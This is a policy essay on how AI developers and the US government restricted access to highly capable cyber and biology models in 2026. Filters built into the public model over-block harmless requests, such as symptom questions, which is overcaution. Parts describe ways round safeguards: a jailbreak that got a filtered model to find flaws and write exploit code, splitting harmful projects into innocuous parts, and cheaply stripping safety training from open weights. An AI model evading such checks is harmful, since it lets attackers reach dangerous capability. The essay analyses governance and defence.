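On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it to about 50 organisations. No law required the company to hold the model back, and it chose the users itself. This was roughly the reverse of how DNA suppliers work, since they sell to almost any laboratory and refuse a few orders. Nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with safeguards.

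### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributed its hacking skill to its general strength in coding and reasoning. In its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Anthropic's staff had spent a few weeks running the model on widely used software. They found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, on a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. The model also combined several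 flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's account into complete control of a machine.

Maintainers had fixed these flaws before Anthropic described them. For many others, the company published only a hash, a short code computed from the flaw's details. Nobody can recover the details from the hash. Once Anthropic releases them, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that the company had them in April.

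In the system card for Mythos Preview, its report on testing the model, Anthropic said it was not releasing the model generally because of the large increase in capabilities. In its April announcement, the company predicted that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, so it planned to give defenders a head start on repairs.

Most of this evidence came from Anthropic, which sells the model. In April, outsiders could check only the repaired flaws whose technical details Anthropic had published, not the total of thousands.

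### Project Glasswing's terms and members

Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could search their own code and open-source code for flaws and run simulated attacks on their own systems. Anthropic asked partners to share as much as they could of what they learned, and promised a public report within 90 days.

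Anthropic paid for much of the early use, with up to $100 million in credits. After that, Mythos Preview would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The company gave another $4 million to organisations that support the security of open-source software, whose maintainers often could not have paid for the model.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including more from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

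Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A single hospital would struggle to meet that standard. But many of the new partners were vendors whose code thousands of other organisations use. When a hospital's software supplier fixes a flaw, the hospital benefits even if it never uses the model itself. This is the strongest argument for a short access list in cybersecurity, though it depends on suppliers issuing fixes and customers installing them.

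Many organisations still wanted access to the model and had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for it, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

### Ten thousand flaws to repair

By June, the original partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, or about 200 per partner. The figure is Anthropic's, and it does not show how many of those flaws a publicly available model would also have found.

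It also counts discoveries, which protect no one until somebody writes a fix and users install it. Anthropic acknowledged that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. A joint report by three security bodies, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, concluded that in the near term organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" by attackers using AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop.

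Publicly available models were already useful for fixing flaws. In three weeks, customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Security, which is built on the generally available Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI's comparable product had helped fix more than 3,000 serious flaws by mid-April. These totals cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the products, but they suggest that much of the defensive work did not need a restricted model.

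### The public release of Fable 5

In its 2 June announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough to release a model like Mythos to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that had. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with filters that pass requests on some topics, including cybersecurity, to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes the two as the same underlying model. Glasswing members got Mythos 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas.

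Anthropic had written on 2 June that it was hard to make safeguards both strong and precise. To launch quickly, it gave up some precision and set the release's filters to catch too much. The filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes over harmless requests. The risk justified some caution. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos had needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows.

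Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview. Anthropic suspended both new models after the US government's order of 12 June and later restored them.

With Fable, Anthropic moved close to the system that DNA suppliers use. Almost anyone can be a customer, software checks each request, and people with a legitimate need for the dangerous material can get it by proving who they are. As with DNA, the checks produce false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced changes on 7 August that cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Users had been switched to the weaker model when they asked about symptoms and laboratory results. If the new filters still catch the dangerous requests, most of the earlier interventions in biology were unnecessary.

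Outside the restricted subjects, the public version, Fable 5.2, now performs nearly as well as Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research tasks, and the company attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's filters intervened. Anthropic had confined the whole model for nine weeks, but since June it has confined only a few of the model's abilities.

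### OpenAI's verified users

OpenAI started with a broader group when it launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, two months before Glasswing (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). On 14 April it announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. It also announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. The model could also analyse compiled programs for flaws or malicious behaviour without their source code.

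OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI wanted to admit people by objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate the decisions over time. This addresses a weakness of Glasswing, since a small firm can have serious security flaws but no chance of affecting 100 million people. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the change as a shift from limiting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

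OpenAI was less open with its most permissive models. At first, only vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in May. OpenAI told customers that a purchase or contract alone would not give them access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, and that ordinary GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals would be enough for most defenders.

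The company became more restrictive as its models became more dangerous. On its own risk scale for cybersecurity, it rated GPT-5.4 "High" and GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, "Critical". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 known Linux flaws and built working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Fortune, 2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers could use the model at first. This was similar to Anthropic's approach in April, although OpenAI had promised to avoid deciding centrally who could defend themselves.

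### Biology models for vetted laboratories

OpenAI also restricts GPT-Rosalind, a biology model it introduced on 16 April for drug discovery and related research. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) requires organisations to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have rules and oversight to prevent misuse, and limit the model to approved users in a secure environment. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna.

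At first only qualified business customers in the United States could apply. OpenAI opened applications to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, neither buying a subscription nor joining an approved customer's workspace gives access. OpenAI has a separate *Life Science Research Special Access Program* for selected institutions that want a less restricted version of its ordinary services.

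The benefit of GPT-Rosalind seems to vary by task. In April it beat the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on six of the eleven tasks in a set of laboratory research problems, with the largest gain in designing the DNA and enzymes needed to copy genes. OpenAI also tested the model on unpublished RNA sequences and compared it with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The best of the model's ten answers ranked above 95% of the experts at predicting what a sequence would do and above about 84% at designing new ones. Taking the best of ten overstates how well a typical answer does, although a laboratory could generate ten answers and test them all.

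### Who can use Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. As before, they are the same underlying model, and both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone with a paid plan can use Fable. Biologists can apply for Mythos through a life sciences programme, and security workers through one that Anthropic expanded on 6 October. The conditions in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* divide security users into three groups:

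| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking flaws | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's systems | Authorised attacks on power grids, flight systems or interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
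| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

An independent researcher with a passport and a phone camera can therefore apply to use a successor to the model that only about 50 organisations had in April. They can expect an answer in two days. Researchers at this level still face filters on the most dangerous requests. The original Glasswing members are moving to Specialized Access, where Anthropic reviews each new application together with the US government. Anthropic thinks Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure, so running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access.

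Anyone Anthropic refuses can reapply after seven days. The company can narrow or withdraw a customer's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. DNA suppliers are similarly free to turn customers away.

### How to confine a general-purpose model

All these arrangements depend on hosted access. The developer can see which account sent a request, but not whether the approved person sent it or what happens to the answer afterwards. It sees less when customers reach the model through another company's cloud service. Amazon's Bedrock, for example, does not yet support human review of automated safety warnings, so most Bedrock customers cannot join Anthropic's security programme.

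To establish who is applying, Anthropic can ask individuals for government identification and a live photograph, and it asks companies for their registration number. Penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission, also need evidence of their work, such as certifications or public credit for finding a flaw. Faking such evidence is much harder than inventing a company name, as the Guardian did to buy smallpox DNA. But a skilled tester with a clean record can still have bad intentions. Anthropic also relies on organisations to attest to many of their own security measures, including background checks on staff.

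Filters check what a user asks for. They can detect a request for an exploit, but the same request could come from a bank testing its own website or from someone trying to rob the bank, and the code doesn't show whether the user has permission. A user may also split a harmful project into parts that each look harmless. A filter strict enough to catch all of these would block a lot of ordinary programming.

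A developer can instead train a specialised version, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4-Cyber, and give it only to approved users. The public model then keeps its refusal behaviour. Anthropic uses one underlying model and changes the filters for each customer. This is simpler to maintain, but anyone who defeats Fable's filters gets the same abilities as Mythos users. Specialisation only partly reduces that risk, because the specialised version builds on skills the public model already has. Neither method verifies anything about the user.

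Contracts prohibit some misuse that software cannot detect. OpenAI forbids approved security customers from reselling access or building it into products for others, and requires them to work only on systems they own or have permission to test. Anthropic requires a security firm to get separate approval before using the model for its clients. The firm's staff must operate the model and review the results, and the clients cannot prompt it themselves. A developer can expel a customer for breaching the contract, but only if the developer learns of the breach.

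Detecting misuse depends mainly on logs. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' prompts and responses for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Reviewing logs can uncover patterns that aren't visible in any single request, such as an account that keeps attacking systems its owner does not control. But the review may find the problem only after the damage has happened, and the logs contain confidential information that banks and hospitals may not want to leave with a supplier. Some customers are exempt from this retention, and Anthropic is preparing a system that keeps the records on the customer's own infrastructure while automated monitoring continues.

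An AI company with logs can see much more of how its product is used than an encryption exporter could, and about as much as the gatekeeper who watched the Cray in New Delhi. But the gatekeeper had only one machine to watch, while AI companies have to rely on software to pick out the few conversations that a person should read.

### A bank with two uses for one model

Suppose a bank gets Defense Access for the 60 people who protect its systems. Programmers in its trading division want the best available model to write software that buys and sells shares.

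The bank's administrator can grant access to the security team and leave the trading programmers out. On an Enterprise plan, the administrator does this by assigning roles. For access through Anthropic's programming interface, the administrator creates a separate workspace. Anthropic's smaller Team plan does not allow this separation because approval covers every user.

One of the trading programmers then asks a friend in security to run a job. The identity check would not stop this, since the bank and the friend are both genuine. The filters screen for subjects such as hacking and biology, and share-pricing software resembles neither. The security programme covers work to protect the bank's own code, so the friend may check the trading software for flaws but not rewrite it to make better trades. However, the two requests could contain the same files and differ by one sentence. Both would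 appear in the logs, but a reviewer looking for cyberattacks would have little reason to question either.

In December 2026 the programmer has almost nothing to gain from this diversion, because the bank can buy Fable 5.2 openly for the same price. In April the temptation would have been much greater, because Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model on a range of coding tests and most banks could not get it at any price. A bank on the list could have used it to build better trading software than its excluded competitors. To prevent that, Anthropic would have had to examine ordinary programming requests and judge their commercial purpose.

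The 1998 encryption rule for online merchants had a similar weakness, because the seller could not see whether a shop was encrypting orders or general messages. Restricting only the dangerous abilities mostly avoids this problem, because the approved customer's other projects then don't need the restricted version.

Some kinds of diversion remain attractive. Suppose the bank also has Red Team Access, and its testers attack another firm's trading platform. Someone with authority over each system has to approve the test in advance, but the bank itself confirms that this happened. The logs are more useful here because they may show the target, and Anthropic could ask why a bank is attacking another firm's platform.

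### Two proposals for deciding access

Anthropic and OpenAI developed their lists as new models appeared. Differential access is a more systematic approach that aims to give defenders an advantage over attackers. Before choosing a policy, a developer assesses how dangerous the model's abilities are, which defenders could use it safely, and how many people depend on those defenders.

The developer promotes access to lower-risk models, and may pay defenders to adopt them or publish the weights. It manages access to more capable models by vetting users and giving trusted ones more freedom. For the most dangerous abilities, such as those that would let a small criminal group attack like a well-funded state, it denies access by default and makes exceptions for a few defenders. Organisations without access can still benefit. For example, a government could keep such a model to itself but use it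 to test a water company's defences, with permission, and tell the company what to repair.

Anthropic's choices in 2026 fit this scheme fairly well. It denied access to Mythos Preview by default in April and was managing access to that model's successors by October. Safeguards can move a model towards wide release, as with Fable, because they reduce what an ordinary user can do with it.

The best argument for differential access is that attackers can get a model without the developer's permission, by stealing one, building one, or waiting for an open-weight model to catch up. If the developer has refused everyone, defenders will have weaker tools when that happens. But vetting can widen the gap between defenders. Schools, water companies and small hospitals are frequent targets, and few have the staff to use such a model or meet the security conditions for access. A developer can help them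 indirectly by giving priority to the companies that supply their software and security services.

In September 2026, Toh and Jain proposed a three-tier system that would take decisions about access away from developers. An independent body would assign each AI system to a tier, and an international organisation would publish common criteria. Systems for learning would be open to everyone, including anonymous users, and developers could publish these systems' weights. Researchers and businesses would register to use stronger systems for exploration, with more checks as capability increased. Vetted organisations in the top tier would use frontier AI through hosted or similarly controlled access, and their activity would be logged.

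Their strongest argument is that a developer loses control of a model after publishing its weights. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. A regulator can learn little about thousands of altered copies from safety tests on the original model, and nobody can recall or repair those copies. If a frontier model turns out to be more dangerous than it appeared in testing, its developer can correct the mistake only if it still hosts the model.

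The two proposals would probably lead to different access rules for Fable 5.2. Under differential access, a powerful model can be suitable for the public if its filters are effective. Toh and Jain would instead set a model's tier by its highest score on any scale, so a model as capable as Fable would most likely be in the top tier, which is closed to ordinary customers. The bank's trading programmers might also lose access unless the bank passed vetting for that use, because Toh and Jain count financial market operations as a high-consequence field.

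Their evidence supports that result less strongly than it supports the ban on publishing frontier weights. Anthropic hosts Fable, so it can tighten a filter, close an account or withdraw the model. A stricter rule would still protect against filter failures that Anthropic has not yet noticed, but it would deny everyone else a model they mostly use for other things.

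## The US government's control over who may use new models, from June 2026

In June 2026 the US government took over some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions about who could use their newest models. President Trump first asked developers to cooperate voluntarily. Ten days later his Commerce Secretary used export law against two Anthropic models, and by the end of the month OpenAI was holding back its next release at the White House's request.

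| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use the models afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable: the public. Mythos: a small group of partners |
| 12 June | Commerce Department requires a licence for any foreign national | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts listed organisations | Mythos: some US organisations. Fable: no customers |
| 26 June | OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies |
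| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on Anthropic | Fable: the public, from 1 July |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 | The public |

### Executive Order 14409

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order Trump signed on 2 June, deals almost entirely with cybersecurity. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide whether a model's hacking skills make it a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The period was 90 days in a May draft, according to Tom's Hardware.

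The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public gets it. The order doesn't limit how long a model can stay available only to the partners.

A clause in the order bars officials from treating its section on frontier models as authority to require a licence or pre-release clearance. The clause applies only to that section, and another part of the order preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department soon used one of those powers.

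The order also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". This is the closest the order comes to a list of approved sectors, but it doesn't entitle a hospital or bank to anything. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order did not define a covered frontier model. The report also warns that a voluntary review will miss some models if major developers decline to take part, and may miss some dangers if it is too short. Three days after signing the order, Trump told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff.

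### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after the public release of Fable 5. Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

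The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States because export law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export to their home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and the encryption rules use the same idea. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a foreign person, for this purpose, is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident. A Canadian visiting Chicago therefore needed a licence to use Fable, as did Anthropic's foreign employees, including any who had helped build it.

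Anthropic could not separate these people from its other users. An e-mail address and a payment card do not show citizenship, and an internet address shows at most where someone is. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

Business customers made the problem harder. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* pointed out that many had built Claude into coding software, sales platforms and internal tools that send requests to the model automatically. A foreign contractor could use Fable through one of these tools without opening an Anthropic account. To obey the order and keep the model running, Anthropic would have needed every such customer to check its staff that evening.

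Anthropic instead disabled both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the order did not cover. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described Fable as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. With more time and fewer users, the company could have checked identities, as it now does for applicants to its security programme.

Nationality was also a poor guide to who was dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a hospital's security team in Lyon lost access.

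### The bypass that Amazon found

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic had deliberately set Fable's filters to block more than necessary, so a user could get past them and still obtain only something probably harmless. Anthropic argued that this had happened in Amazon's case. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit demonstration.

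This resembles how officials tested the market for satellite pictures of Israel, by checking what a buyer could already get elsewhere. It is a good argument that the flaws in Amazon's report did not justify a ban, but it does not show what a more persistent attacker might have got out of Fable with the same technique. Anthropic was also testing its own product. On 12 June the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

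Some of the best evidence for the government's concern came from Anthropic. The company describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable is the same model with stronger safeguards. It also expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. If that happened before software makers had fixed their products, foreign intelligence services could use the model's hacking abilities through an ordinary account. The law firm Mayer Brown wrote in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for this worry, although it knew of no precedent for applying such a control to all foreigners.

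Anthropic replied that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses. It argued that if one such weakness were enough reason to withdraw a model, all the leading developers would essentially have to stop releasing new models.

The dispute was hard to settle because the industry had no agreed measure of how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The measure would score a jailbreak on how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into a real attack, and how easily other people could find it. If Anthropic's account is right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two criteria.

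### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter also depended on a new reading of export law. He cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and a rule about products that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown believed this was the first time the Commerce Department had treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.

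The department had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use cloud software remotely was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

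A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code. That requirement is legally hard to apply to Fable's users, who had only hosted access and so never received the weights.

The Harvard Law Review essay expected the government to argue that access amounts to release because users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. It responds that engineers can, with a lot of effort, reconstruct something like an ordinary program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules do not count sharing that version as a deemed export. Another theory, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that a single answer from a model could count as technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled product. However, Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any such answers.

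Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The government withdrew the controls a week later, before a court had ruled. The Clinton administration had similarly rewritten its encryption rules while Daniel Bernstein's case was pending. Bernstein had won on free speech grounds, and the policy writer Dean Ball, quoted by thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thinks the most important legal questions about AI now concern free speech.

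Members of Congress wanted to know how officials had reached the decision. In a letter of 18 June released by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they asked who would decide whether to restore access, and whether the department would consult the public before applying such controls more generally. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to.

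### How the Anthropic models came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which allowed organisations named in an annex to use Mythos 5 without a licence. According to the text reproduced by Tech Policy Press, the exemption included those organisations' foreign national employees. It also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

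Fable stayed offline for four more days, although it had the stronger safeguards. Mythos could return first because it had few users and the government knew who they were. Within two weeks, the rule for Mythos had changed from restricting foreigners to restricting unvetted users, so nationality no longer mattered for people whose employer was on the list.

The department lifted all the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupted more harmless programming work. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for their research. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the two sides had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

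Anthropic wrote that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had examined both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If the testers did think that of the old safeguards, it is harder to see why the department needed to take Fable away from everyone instead of asking for the new filter while the model stayed online.

### GPT-5.6 and the 20 companies

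While Fable was still offline, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told employees in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), referred more vaguely to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which might mean no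 more than that OpenAI had sent officials a list.

OpenAI withheld three models from the public. Sol was the strongest. OpenAI said the mid-priced Terra was roughly equal to GPT-5.5, which customers could already use, and cost half as much. Luna was cheaper still. OpenAI reported better hacking skills in all three, so officials had some reason to look at them together. But customers also had to wait for Terra and Luna, which for most work mainly offered a lower price.

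Sol was less alarming than the order of 12 June might suggest. In OpenAI's tests on Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI rated it below "Critical" on its cybersecurity scale. The company also acknowledged that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and cited that uncertainty as a reason for a phased release.

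CAISI tested the models, and OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer its questions. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch broadly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

A White House official rejected this description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. But OpenAI also said it had received a green light from the government, according to Fortune (2026). Altman told CNBC about a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

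### Gold Eagle and the trusted partners

The executive order also created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the administration launched in July. The Treasury Department houses it, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Gold Eagle takes in reports of flaws from companies and open-source projects, has them verified, decides which are most urgent and coordinates the repairs. It also tries to stop several organisations from scanning the same software.

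This addresses the backlog of unrepaired flaws that the first Mythos users ran into. Officials confirmed that Gold Eagle would use restricted models, including Mythos, according to The National CIO Review's *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses*.

The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on a "wartime footing" against software flaws. The announcement did not include the number of flaws repaired. The Congressional Research Service was concerned that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its next budget, and that a central collection of unrepaired flaws and confidential details about models would be an attractive target for hackers.

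Gold Eagle spreads the benefits of a restricted model without widening access to it. Only trusted partners can get direct access before a public release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the most sought-after in corporate America, and reported that companies were struggling to understand the programme.

A company that wants to be a trusted partner has no definition to consult comparable to the 1998 encryption rule, which a foreign bank could read in the Federal Register to see whether it qualified. The company may therefore do better to lobby officials than to improve its security.

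### A framework that nobody can read

The executive order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary review. On 3 August the White House announced that they had finished. It did not release the document or the tests, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

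There is a reasonable argument for keeping the tests secret. A developer that knows the questions can train a model to do badly on them, and a detailed list of dangerous hacking skills would help attackers. But officials could, without revealing the tests, publish the rules about who may apply for access, how long a review lasts and how a company can contest the result.

Staff from large technology companies reviewed the framework at the White House on 4 August. The next day, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would not apply to open-source or open-weight models, citing three unnamed people familiar with the policy.

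Officials may have had practical reasons for the exemption. The best open models were still weaker than the best American closed ones, and many come from Chinese developers that have little reason to submit to an American review. It also makes little sense to limit access to trusted partners first when anyone will soon be able to download the model's weights.

The framework still exempts the models that are hardest to correct after release. If an open model reached the level that worried officials in June, the framework as reported would not give them a chance to test it before release. It would also delay releases by American developers of closed models but not by their open-model competitors.

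Some critics think the secrecy itself favours large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small company building its first frontier model could not plan for a review whose terms only its larger rivals had seen. CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, reported the same on 13 October. Conner wrote that outsiders still did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers or whether developers may share a model with foreign governments.

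### Licensing in all but name

Adam Conner had already made a broader case against the system in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal research group that often criticises Trump. He argued that officials now decide what standards a model must meet, which customers get it early and when the public can have it. In his view, no single step amounts to licensing, but together the steps have the same effect.

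The government forced Anthropic's models offline on 12 June, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to a request it disliked. Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly. Based on this sequence of events, Conner thinks OpenAI took the Anthropic order as a warning, and that any developer would now do the same.

The White House's denial may be legally correct. Officials do not appear to have ordered OpenAI to wait, and the executive order creates no penalty for a developer that refuses a review. But OpenAI did wait, and when it stopped waiting, it said publicly that it had a green light. It had also just seen the government take a competitor's best products off the market in an evening. That makes the request close to a requirement for a developer deciding whether to launch, at least until a developer refuses one and faces no consequences.

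Ordinary licensing would in some ways constrain officials more than the 2026 requests do. When encryption exporters needed licences in the 1990s, the government kept count of applications and refusals, and a refused exporter at least knew it had been refused. The public has no such count for the 2026 requests, and a company left off the list may never learn why. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy", made through separate interventions at individual companies.

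The government's defenders can point out that the interventions were short. Fable was offline for 18 days and GPT-5.6 was limited for 13, while Congress might have needed years to pass a licensing law. Early testing also gives officials a chance to find a bypass like Amazon's before millions of people can use it. Conner partly agrees, writing that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

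Conner objects mainly to leaving the power with the president alone, because a president could use it to favour political allies. The administration had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over its attempt to label the company a supply chain risk. Conner wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override. He regards two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address these problems.

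Anthropic's position is close to his. Even on the day it lost Fable, the company wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It later asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, which would bind Anthropic but also protect it from being singled out again.

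OpenAI objected to the restriction when it announced the GPT-5.6 preview, writing that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, security teams and foreign partners. It cooperated because it thought this was the quickest way to a public release, and it wanted the government to develop a repeatable process for later models. OpenAI has nonetheless limited its own strongest security models to approved customers.

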